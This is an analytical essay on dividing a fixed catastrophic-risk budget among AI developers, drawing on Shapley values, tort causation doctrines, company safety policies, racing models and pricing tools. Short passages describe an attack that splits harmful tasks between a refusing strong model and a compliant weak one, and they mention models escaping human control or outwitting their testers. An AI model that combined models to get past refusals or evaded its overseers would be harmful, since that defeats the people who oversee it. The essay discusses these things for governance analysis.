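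If two developers' models each carry a 10% risk and would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk is also 10%. Removing either model would leave that total unchanged, so each developer's marginal risk is zero, and a regulator that assigned risk on that basis would assign none of the 10% to anyone. The same regulator would overcount if each model were harmless alone but the two together carried a 10% risk. Removing either model would then remove the whole risk, so the regulator would assign 10% to each developer, or 20% in total.

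### Averaging over the order of arrival

Measuring marginal risks in order of release does make them add up, but with complete overlap the first developer then pays for 10% and the second for nothing, even if they released their models a day apart. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, removes this dependence on timing. It is the average of a participant's marginal contribution over all possible orders of arrival. Two developers can arrive in two orders, so each one's share is

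(10% + 9%) ÷ 2 = 9.5% if the risks are independent, and

(10% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 5% if they overlap completely.

The shares now add up to the totals of 19% and 10%. With n developers, the share of developer i is

the sum over all groups S without i of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where s is the number of developers in S and v(S) is the risk if only that group acted. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly that group arrives before i.

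| Rule | Independent risks (total 19%) | Complete overlap (total 10%) | Harm only in combination (total 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk | 10% + 10% | 10% + 10% | 0% + 0% |
| Marginal risk, given the other | 9% + 9% | 0% + 0% | 10% + 10% |
| Order of release | 10% + 9% | 10% + 0% | 0% + 10% |
| Shapley value | 9.5% + 9.5% | 5% + 5% | 5% + 5% |
| Market shares of 75% and 25% | 14.25% + 4.75% | 7.5% + 2.5% | 7.5% + 2.5% |

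Attributing risk by order of release makes the first developer responsible for any risk that later models share, which gives every developer a reason to let someone else go first. When models are dangerous only in combination, developers instead have a reason to release before the others, because the last one to release is held responsible for all of the combined risk.

The choice of rule hardly matters if the risks are independent and as small as those in the running example. Five developers that each carry a risk of 200 in a million over the decade have a combined risk of 999.6 in a million, and the Shapley value attributes 199.9 to each. If the five risks overlap completely, the combined risk is 200 in a million, and each developer's share is zero under marginal risk, 40 under the Shapley value and 200 under absolute risk.

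### What makes the average fair, and what it costs

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, recommend the Shapley value to courts for dividing damages. It is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, someone whose participation never changes the harm a group causes pays nothing, participants who contribute equally pay equally, and dividing two harms separately gives the same result as dividing them together. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, also prefers it to comparing the world with and without one person, a method that gives odd results when several people act.

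Despite these attractive properties, the formula leaves out most of what people mean by fairness. It uses only each developer's effect on risk and ignores how careful the developer was, what it knew and what good its model does. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) mentions a related objection, that whoever contributes most to a joint task may end up with most of the blame. Like equal shares per developer, the formula also rewards a company for splitting in two. If one of two completely overlapping developers split, its owners' share would rise from 5% to 6.7%.

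The calculation needs a risk estimate for every possible group of participants. Five developers form 31 groups, which is manageable. Twenty models form more than a million, and the example's 200 models form about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. A computer can instead average over a random sample of the orders in which participants join, but someone must still supply the risk estimates. A reader commenting on *an interactive shapley value explainer* identifies this as the obstacle to using the method on real problems, because each group's value takes a lot of work to calculate. A regulator dividing a risk in advance must also estimate the total, whereas courts know the size of the harm they are dividing.

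### When several causes would each have been enough

Courts faced the problem of complete overlap long before AI. Two people carelessly start fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Under the usual test of causation, a defendant caused the harm only if it would not have happened without their act. Neither person caused the house's destruction by this test, so courts have made an exception and held both liable.

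Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe has the same gap. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), quotes the definition, under which the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two models each made the same attack possible, neither would meet this definition, because the attack could still occur with the other.

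Williams and colleagues compare AI developers with the owners of asbestos mines. In their example, a worker spends his career at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each owner can say that its precautions would have made no difference, since the other four mines also exposed him. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could be held liable in the same way, though they don't attempt a full legal analysis.

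One test that reaches this result counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). Any two of the five mines are sufficient to cause the disease and one alone is not, so all five count as causes. The test doesn't determine the size of each owner's share, but it can be calculated with the Shapley value, which here is a fifth for each owner.

The size of a Shapley share can be very sensitive to facts that nobody knows. Ferey and Dehez discuss an example by the law professor Michael Green, in which 100 units of asbestos cause lung cancer and 21 companies each exposed the victim to 5 units. Each company's Shapley share is 1/21. If a 22nd company had added only half a unit, its share would be zero, because 20 of the others are enough without it and 19 are too few even with it. But if the threshold were 100.3 units, any 21 of the 22 companies would be enough and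 20 would not, so the smallest would owe 1/22, the same as each of the others.

Treating the threshold as unknown gives more sensible shares. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere up to the full 105.5 units, the average Shapley shares are proportional to the doses, at 4.7% for each large company and 0.5% for the small one. An AI regulator is unlikely to know such thresholds exactly, so it has a good reason to prefer proportional shares to precise calculations of whose dose crosses the threshold.

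### Shares of a market

In the asbestos cases several companies contributed to the harm, but in other cases only one did and nobody can tell which. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1980, concerned DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that could cause cancer in their daughters years later. About 200 companies had made it from an identical formula. Judith Sindell could not find out which company had made the DES her mother took, and only five companies remained in the appeal.

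The court let her case proceed by four votes to three. If she sued the makers of a "substantial percentage" of the drug, each would owe a part of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that its product was not the one that had harmed her. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born. The majority reasoned that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm its own product had caused. The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay a victim it had very probably never harmed.

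The majority's reasoning relies on errors evening out over a large number of victims, which can't happen with a catastrophe that occurs only once. But the dissent's complaint is also weaker against a risk budget, because a regulator that assigns developers their shares of a risk in advance doesn't accuse any of them of having caused harm.

The greater difficulty is that some AI models are more dangerous than others for the same amount of use. Suppose one developer has 60% of all use and another has 5%, but the second developer's model is fifty times as dangerous per hour. The smaller developer then creates about four times as much risk as the larger. A regulator can base shares of the risk on use only if it multiplies each model's use by an estimate of how dangerous that model is.

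Dividing liability by market share could still help when a model's weights are published. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if its weights are public than if it is hosted, because a hosted model leaves logs. The need to prove causation therefore gives an advantage to developers who choose the riskier form of release. A developer that had to pay in proportion to its share of dangerous use would lose this advantage, although downloads are a poor guide to how much people use a model and what they use it for.

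### Models that are dangerous together

Tests have shown that models can be more dangerous in combination than alone. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that did not. On one set of programming tasks, the pair succeeded 43% of the time, compared with about 3% for the weaker model alone and 0% for the stronger one. The models tested are now long out of date, and the exact figures are uncertain because another AI model graded the answers, but the gap is too large to be a grading error.

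The Shapley value divides the 43% into about 23 points for the weaker model and 20 for the stronger. The stronger model's developer would thus carry nearly half the responsibility for a harm that its model refused to commit. This is right as a description of cause, because the pair needed the stronger model's ability, but it seems harsh as a judgement of blame. A regulator that based penalties on these shares would give the careful developer little credit for its safeguards.

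Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should keep testing combinations of models for as long as a model is in use, since any new release could create a new danger. An old model's share of the risk can therefore grow when another company releases a model. Williams and colleagues cite Jones and colleagues' result when they argue that two risky models probably give an attacker more help than one. Later work, such as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), also looks beyond the single model.

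### Chains of companies

Companies also contribute to a single product in sequence. Suppose one company trains a model, a second publishes a modified version without the safeguards, and a third supplies tools that let the model act on other computers. Together they create a risk of 12 in a million. The table shows each company's share of this risk, in that order, for two versions of the scenario.

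| Rule | Harm requires all three | Harm requires the trainer and either of the others |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 12, 12, 12 | 12, 0, 0 |
| Order of release | 0, 0, 12 | 0, 12, 0 |
| Shapley value | 4, 4, 4 | 8, 2, 2 |

Under the NESS test, all three companies are causes in both versions. Market share is useless here because the companies sell different things. The last column has the same structure as a case in Ferey and Dehez, where 75 units of a chemical are enough to kill the fish in a pond and three firms pour in 50, 30 and 30. Under the but-for test, only the first firm is a cause, although it could not have killed the fish alone.

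In that column, the Shapley value assigns the company that removed the safeguards only a sixth of the total, the same as the toolmaker. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would instead move liability from the trainer towards whoever removed the safeguards. American legal guidance allows for this by dividing damages in two steps, first by causation and then by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, show that a version of the Shapley value with unequal weights matches these two steps, though someone still has to choose the weights.

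Each developer's share of the risk should depend partly on what the model's trainer could have known. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that model providers can't fully anticipate risks that appear only with a particular set of tools. But a company that publishes weights knows that others will modify them, and it is the only one in the chain that could have kept them private. This is a reason to keep counting modified copies in the original developer's lifetime charge.

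Existing law and recent proposals assign responsibility differently. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider, and a revised directive makes the manufacturers of defective software and components strictly liable, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would let victims recover their full damages from any frontier developer in the chain. That developer could then recover part of the payment from the others according to their causal contributions. The bill exempts toolmakers and smaller companies that only adapt a model, so in both versions of the example the trainer might have to pay for the full risk of 12 in a million.

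Two limits in the bill would leave some shared risk unassigned to any developer. First, the bill covers harm from published weights for only five years. If the yearly risk grew by half each year, the first five years would contain 12% of the ten-year risk. Second, the bill counts 100 deaths as a catastrophe if they come from a single event or, over twelve months, from one developer's models. If two developers' models each killed 60 people in separate accidents, neither developer would reach that threshold.

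### Leaving part of the risk undivided

A regulator doesn't have to divide the whole risk budget among developers. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to apportion blame, but it also cites the philosopher D. E. Cooper, who argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility can't always be split among its members. In the running example, the agency could give each of the five developers 180 in a million instead of 200 and reserve the remaining 100 for risks that arise only from the combination of their models. Each developer would then be responsible for a share of the risk that it can estimate from its own models.

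The drawback is that no single developer would gain much by reducing the joint risk. To address this, the agency could make access for combined testing a condition of every licence and return part of the reserve to all five developers if the tests showed less risk than it had assumed.

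## The argument that one developer's contribution makes no difference

Every rule for dividing a joint risk assumes that each developer should answer for some part of it. A developer can deny this by arguing that its own models change almost nothing:

1. If this developer doesn't build a given system, somebody else will soon build an equivalent one.
2. Once an equivalent system exists, another one adds little risk.
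3. A developer answers only for the difference it makes.
4. It may therefore discount the risk from its own system, almost to zero.

The claim in the first step is called replaceability. All the developers can make the argument at once. In the running example, each of the five has an allocation of 200 in a million over the decade. If each discounts its own risk by citing the other four, the risks they count add up to nearly zero, while the public bears the full 1,000 in a million.

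### Taking part to make AI safer

Companies also defend their work with the similar-sounding claim that a careful developer lowers the total risk by taking part. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy published safety techniques and compete for staff who care about responsible practices. He asks recruits who say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

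This claim contradicts the no-difference argument, because a company that can improve its rivals' safeguards makes a difference. It can probably also make its rivals hurry. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on safety but also speeds up the field by being ahead. Thezvi objects that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that its best practices are still far from adequate.

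Suppose four rivals each create a catastrophic risk of 50 in a million a year, or 200 in a million together. A careful developer enters, adds 20 of its own and persuades each rival to cut its risk to 40. The total falls to 180. But if the new competition also makes each rival release a quarter more models, each rival's risk returns to 50 and the total rises to 220. Whether the careful developer's entry reduces the total risk therefore depends on how rivals respond.

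### What the companies have written

Several companies' safety policies let them take their competitors' conduct into account. Williams and colleagues found such language, explicit or implied, in at least six of the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025. Four companies had added or changed such language within about two years.

| Company | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" | October 2024 to May 2025: might lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
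| OpenAI | 2023: nothing on competitors' models | April 2025: a section on marginal risk |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025: adopting its protocols may depend on whether others do | September 2025: drops that line, but may relax security if public models of similar ability have less |
| Meta | None | February 2025: counts only catastrophes that a model would "uniquely" enable |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, came closest to stating the argument. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a dangerous threshold without proper ones, because the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic would be "small". Anthropic promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The policy still contained a promise from its first version. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that promise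 committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

Since version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic has relied on the argument that if it paused alone, careless rivals would set the pace, though it concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet. If Anthropic finds that the industry's risk is high but goes ahead because its own marginal risk is low, the current policy requires it to explain how its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how far the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if its marginal risk is small. These rules require Anthropic to disclose when it uses the argument, but they don't limit how much risk it can justify that way.

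The policy also has commitments that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, it must match their overall safety or delay.

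The most important case falls between these, when a careless competitor is close behind Anthropic. One such competitor is enough to release Anthropic from both of the policy's commitments to delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too. This case is likely, since Mathur reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

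OpenAI's clause of April 2025 had stricter conditions. The company first had to confirm rigorously that a rival had released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It could then relax its own safeguards only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it had to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition still allows a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attacks and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could meet that condition by stopping 51%. The share of attacks that got through would rise from 1% to 49%, and the only check on this would be the company's own judgement about the overall risk.

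This clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the whole framework. OpenAI has also accepted setbacks without waiting for other developers to do the same. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the company's training pauses and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra to its own safety standards.

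### Whether someone else would build it

It is plausible that a rival would build the same system anyway at the frontier, where developers are months apart and published models follow within a year. But the rival would usually build it later, and the delay has value. If a model creates a risk of 20 in a million a year, having it four months earlier adds nearly 7 in a million. Safety research also continues during the delay. If it removed 8.3% of the remaining danger each month, as Gan assumed, a step that carries a risk of 30 in a million today would carry about 21 in a million after four months.

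The claim also assumes that rivals' plans are fixed. Some rivals are racing because this developer is, and some would accept a limit that applied to everyone, though none would accept it alone. Each of five developers may be right that others would go ahead if it alone held back, even if no one would go ahead if all five held back.

### What a company would have to know

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to relax its safeguards because of a rival must establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk.

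Companies struggle with the first of these even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without knowing whether they were necessary. METR had extensive private data but couldn't determine whether Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the early-warning threshold. An outsider who relies on a rival's published results knows much less, and those results may overstate what the model can do.

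A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge, because companies keep some of them secret and testing a model from outside doesn't reveal all of them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI described having to make costly safety choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A company that doesn't know this can hardly confirm rigorously that a competitor's standards are worse.

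Errors in these assessments won't cancel out, because a company that wants to save money has a reason to overrate its rival's model and underrate its rival's safeguards. Both mistakes would support relaxing its own safeguards.

### When another model adds little risk

Suppose a company gets both facts right: a rival really does sell an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which relaxing its own safeguards would leave the risk of misuse level:

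- Attackers know about the rival's model. Many may not know which model is the most dangerous and may simply try a famous one.
- They can switch to it easily. They may find an open model hard to install, for instance, when they already use a hosted one.
- They gain nothing from using both models together. This is the least likely to hold, given Jones and colleagues' results on pairs of models.

Small departures from these conditions matter. In the earlier example, a model had an absolute misuse risk of 20 in a million, of which only 1 in a million was marginal. The marginal risk is that low only if 95% of the danger comes from attackers who know about the rival's model and could use it equally well. If 90% know about it and 90% of those could switch to it, the share falls to 81%. The marginal risk is then 3.8 in a million, which is most of a model's allocation of 5 in a million, and this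 excludes any danger from using the two models together.

The premise mostly fails for other dangers. The number of accidents grows with the number of people exposed, so a second accident-prone model with its own users adds more accidents. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%, and escaped systems might also help each other. The combined chance could be lower if the models share flaws, but a company would need evidence of that overlap before claiming a lower figure.

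### Whether the margin is the right measure

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether. A laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic doesn't become acceptable because a second laboratory is equally careless. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that no airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers. They note that biologists do sometimes consider marginal risk, treating work on a virus as less worrying if other laboratories already have it. However, those laboratories work under strict outside supervision.

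The critics also point out that there are only about three to ten frontier developers. If they shared the total risk equally, each would account for at least a tenth of it, which would still be too high a risk of extinction.

But equal division can be badly wrong. Suppose each developer has an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence that has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and that the first one built decides the outcome.

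| Developers | Chance that anyone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds far less than a third of the total risk, because somebody else would very probably have built the system anyway. This is a good objection to the arithmetic, but it does little to excuse the developer. Its contribution looks small only in comparison with a total that no society would tolerate, and it is still nearly 29 times the example's entire budget of 0.1%.

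The effect almost vanishes when the risks are independent and as small as those in the running example. A developer that claims a large discount because the danger is already close to certain therefore admits that the budget failed long ago. When the risk is low, a developer can claim a large discount only by showing that its model would fail in the same circumstances as other models.

### Contributions too small to notice

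Philosophers have questioned whether people are responsible only for the difference they make. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he harmed nobody, yet all the villagers go hungry again. Glover argued that if it takes 100 such acts to make a noticeable difference, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

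Glover applied this to harms that come in degrees and treated all-or-nothing outcomes differently. Although a catastrophe is all or nothing, its probability can be divided. A model with a risk of 5 in a million uses one two-hundredth of the 0.1% budget, even though nobody could notice the added risk.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a nuclear reactor with many components, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically. An engineer who ignored all chances that small would ignore every component, and with enough reactors a disaster would soon follow. Parfit also considered two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither makes the victim worse off, given what the other does. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if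 it harms nobody by itself.

His principle explains why two developers with fully overlapping risks can't both deny responsibility. It is less useful to a developer deciding what to do when its rivals will certainly go ahead. If abstaining would save nobody and would deprive people of a useful product, it is hard to see what the victims gain from one company's refusal to take part. A budget can separate responsibility for the risk from the decision to release. Each developer can be assigned a share of the joint risk, for instance by the Shapley value, while the decision to release depends on what the release would change.

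Shelly Kagan later argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that a small contribution often does make a difference in expectation. If a butcher orders 25 more chickens for every 25 sold, a customer who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect is one chicken. By the same reasoning, a 5 in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 40,000 expected deaths, and even someone who is responsible only for the difference they make is responsible for those deaths.

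Mark Budolfson replied in 2019 that real supply chains contain waste and spare stock, which can absorb one customer's choice and make its expected effect much smaller than the average effect. The equivalent for AI is a market in which rivals quickly fill any gap a developer leaves. This is again the claim of replaceability, which a developer has to support with evidence about its rivals. Julia Nefsky (2017) argued that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference, as long as the outcome isn't yet settled. On that view, a developer's restraint can still help as long as enough others might also hold back.

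### Risk creep

Judging each release against the current level of risk can let total risk grow without any single step looking large, even if every estimate is correct, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heating water, and note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned of "risk creep".

Suppose a rule lets developers release any model that raises the industry's yearly risk by no more than 5% of its current level. The risk starts at 10 in a million, and developers release 20 models a year, each adding the full 5%.

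| Time | Releases so far | Industry's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 in a million |
| After one year | 20 | 27 in a million |
| After three years | 60 | 187 in a million |
| After five years | 100 | 1,315 in a million |
| After ten years | 200 | 17% |

The industry uses up its ten-year budget in less than five years, even though every release passes. Requiring smaller steps wouldn't help, because developers could take more of them and keep the same overall pace: two increases of 2.5% compound to slightly more than one of 5%.

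Clauses about competitors can produce a faster version. If one company drops its safeguards, several others may invoke their clauses at once, and the least careful company then sets the standard for all of them. (They may pay for it later. A company that once recognised a danger and guarded against it would find it hard to tell a court that the danger was unforeseeable.)

### How an extra competitor changes the others

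The table with three developers kept the danger of each system at 90%, however many companies were racing. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how competition could change that danger. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The fastest team wins, and its AI is safe with a probability s equal to the safety level it chose. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses

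s = lead over the next team ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Enmity measures how much a team would mind a rival's safe success, from 0 (as good as its own success) to 1 (as bad as a catastrophe). If the leader were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety to overtake.

Adding teams shrinks the average lead, which reduces safety. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly over a range as wide as the advantage a team gains by skipping safety entirely. Going from two teams to five then raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83% at an enmity of 1, and from 42% to 67% at an enmity of 0.5.

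A new competitor can therefore raise the total risk by much more than its own system does. In the earlier example, the third developer raised the chance of catastrophe by 2.88 percentage points. If its arrival also made every developer less careful, so that each system's chance of being safe fell from 10% to 5%, the chance of catastrophe would instead rise by 7.84 points, to 94.24%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the more the teams know about one another's capabilities, the greater the danger. This is a problem for policies under which companies study their rivals, though information about rivals' safeguards might have a different effect. The deliberately simple model assumes that one winner takes everything and that nobody can enforce an agreement, so it is better for describing the pressure on companies than for predicting what they will do.

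### When competitors' conduct should count

Comparison with rivals makes most sense for protection against theft. If anyone can already download a model with the same abilities, spending heavily to protect a similar one from theft prevents little misuse. Google DeepMind's clause covers this case. The EU's Code of Practice also appears to allow comparison with open models for security measures, though its position on other safeguards is less clear.

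There is also a serious argument from competition. Safeguards take staff, time and computing power, and rivals that skip them can use those resources to get ahead. If a careful company with a yearly risk of 20 in a million closed, and its customers moved to rivals that create twice as much risk for the same work, those rivals would add 40 in a million and the total would rise by 20 in a million. This is a reason to weigh the effects of unilateral restraint, but it doesn't support the claim that the careful company's contribution is negligible, because it depends on that company making a large difference.

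A regulator can let developers compare themselves with rivals without letting risk creep up if it keeps a running total of their marginal risks, measured from a fixed baseline at the start of the decade. The baseline should never rise merely because risk has risen. European transport has a similar rule, known by its French initials as GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. For AI, the comparison would be with the most careful developer.

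The yearly increase in risk also needs an industry-wide limit. If each of ten companies may add one percentage point of risk a month, the total can rise by ten points a month. In the example, the industry's limit of 100 in a million a year would limit the increase, because it would stay the same if a company divided a step into smaller ones or a new competitor entered.

OpenAI has proposed something partly similar. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, so that companies taking more precautions don't fall behind. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its model passed each limit. The limits would apply to capability rather than risk, and would be based partly on how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist says is hard to compare between laboratories.

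Companies that set their own limits still face the pressure those limits are meant to relieve. Anthropic plans a shorter wait than Amodei recommended, which Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* links to investors' desire for new models. If every developer had to wait equally long, none would fall behind the others by waiting.

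## Taxes, permits and insurance as ways to price the risk

A developer that waits may lose customers to its rivals, while most of the danger it avoids would have fallen on other people. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. A regulator can correct it by charging the developer for the danger it creates, whether or not anything goes wrong. The charge can be a tax, the price of a permit or an insurance premium.

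### A tax on expected harm

The simplest charge is

tax = probability of catastrophe × assumed loss.

Suppose a model has a 5 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. A tax equal to the expected loss would be $50 million. A developer that can halve the risk for less than $25 million will save money by doing so, and the regulator doesn't need to know how.

The tax depends as much on the assumed loss as on the probability. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A loss of that size would make the tax $80 million per model. If the catastrophe killed eight billion people and the regulator valued each life at $10 million, the tax would be $400 billion, which would stop anyone from releasing a model.

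A tax also doesn't guarantee that the total stays within the budget. In the earlier four-party case, cutting three developers' combined risk from 2,400 to 1,000 in a million required a price of $80 million per 1 in a million. An assumed loss of $10 trillion implies a price of only $10 million. At that price, the developers would remove 175 in a million and leave 2,225, more than twice the budget. To meet the budget with a tax, the regulator would have to value the catastrophe at $80 trillion.

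Many proposals tax something easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe. *AI Cap-and-Trade* lists taxes on data centres' electricity, on computing operations and on the tokens companies sell to users. Like permits for computing power, these taxes don't depend on how dangerous a model is. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) suggests a tax equal to a system's revenue multiplied by a misalignment score from 0 to 1, so a completely misaligned system would keep none of its revenue. But the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in had no paying customers, so it would have owed no tax.

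Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list leakage as a pitfall of AI taxes, since a company may move its work out of the tax's reach. They also note that a tax can fund regulators' expertise, which matters here because pricing the risk requires someone to estimate the probabilities.

### Permits that developers can trade

With tradable permits, the regulator fixes the total risk and lets the price vary, as in the earlier auction of 1,000 permits, each allowing a 1 in a million risk. This controls the total only if every permit represents the same amount of risk.

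Suppose the regulator instead issues 200 permits for one release each. Half the planned releases carry a risk of 1 in a million and half carry a risk of 9 in a million, so the total risk is 1,000 in a million. If the riskier models are more profitable, their developers may buy 50 permits from the developers of safer ones. There are still 200 releases, but the total risk is now 50 × 1 + 150 × 9, or 1,400 in a million.

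Counting permits in units of risk solves this problem, because a model with a risk of 9 in a million needs nine permits. But trading favours developers with optimistic estimates. If a model's true risk is 50 in a million and its developer believes it is 5, the developer needs only five permits and can outbid a more realistic competitor. If it buys them from a company whose estimate of 5 was correct, the total risk rises by 45 in a million. An independent assessor would therefore have to decide how many permits each model needs.

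Trading permits can also raise the total risk when models' risks are correlated. Suppose 100 models share a safety method and can only fail together, while another 100 fail independently, and each model carries a risk of 5 in a million. The first group adds 5 in a million to the total and the second adds about 500. If 50 permits move from the first group to new models that fail independently, the total rises from about 505 to about 755 in a million, even though the number of permits is unchanged.

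This trade is still within the budget of 1,000, because the regulator adds up the separate risks without subtracting the overlap. If the regulator used the slack to issue permits for 99 more independent models, the total would start at 1,000 and the same trade would raise it to 1,250. Permits for overlapping risks are safe to trade only if the regulator gives no discount for the overlap or recalculates the total after every trade.

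### Prices against quantities

If a regulator knew exactly what it costs developers to reduce risk, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which is better when the regulator doesn't know. Suppose that in the four-party case, reducing risk costs twice as much as expected. Under a tax of $80 million, developers would remove only half as much risk as expected, and the total risk would be 1,700 in a million instead of 1,000. Under a cap, the total would stay at 1,000 and the permit price would double to $160 million.

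Which mistake is worse depends on two slopes. Let b measure how quickly the harm from one more unit of risk grows as the total rises, and c how quickly the cost of removing one more unit grows. If σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about that cost, the advantage of a tax over a cap in Weitzman's model is

σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²).

A tax is better when c is larger than b, and a cap when b is larger.

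By this test, a tax at first looks right for catastrophes. Raising the risk from 1,000 to 1,001 in a million adds as much expected harm as raising it from 0 to 1 in a million, so b is zero. If each 1 in a million of risk costs society $80 million, a cap would make developers spend up to $160 million to avoid it, wasting about $28 billion in the example.

But a regulator controls the probability only indirectly, through releases, computing power or capabilities, and the danger may rise sharply at some threshold, such as the point where a model can outwit its testers. Just below such a threshold, b is very large and a cap is much safer than a tax. This argument for a cap is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, each further step within that range adds the same expected harm, which again favours a tax.

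A cap has two other advantages for AI. A regulator can't measure AI risk the way it measures emissions, so it might never notice that a tax was too low. A tax also depends on the loss the regulator assumes, and changing that assumption moved the tax on one model from $50 million to $400 billion. A cap doesn't need that figure. Choosing the ceiling still requires a judgement about how bad the catastrophe would be, but an error in that judgement can't push the permitted risk above the ceiling. A cap therefore seems better for the largest catastrophes, and a tax for frequent, smaller harms such as email fraud.

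### Handing the estimate to an insurer

Taxes and permits rely on officials to estimate the risk, while mandatory insurance relies on an insurer that loses money if its estimate is too low. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, proposed this for experiments that could start a pandemic. Each grant application would include the expected damage as one of the project's costs, so a dangerous experiment would look more expensive than an otherwise similar safe one. Scientists would still decide whether the work was worth funding.

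*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) describes two ways to set the price and keeps both as options. A legislature could make laboratories liable even without negligence (strict liability) and require them to insure against claims up to an industry-wide cap. Or the state could commission its own estimate and charge the laboratory that amount. An insurer has a financial reason to be accurate, whereas politics could sway a state assessor. However, the state's charge also covers harm that no court could trace to a laboratory, such as an attack by someone who learned from published results.

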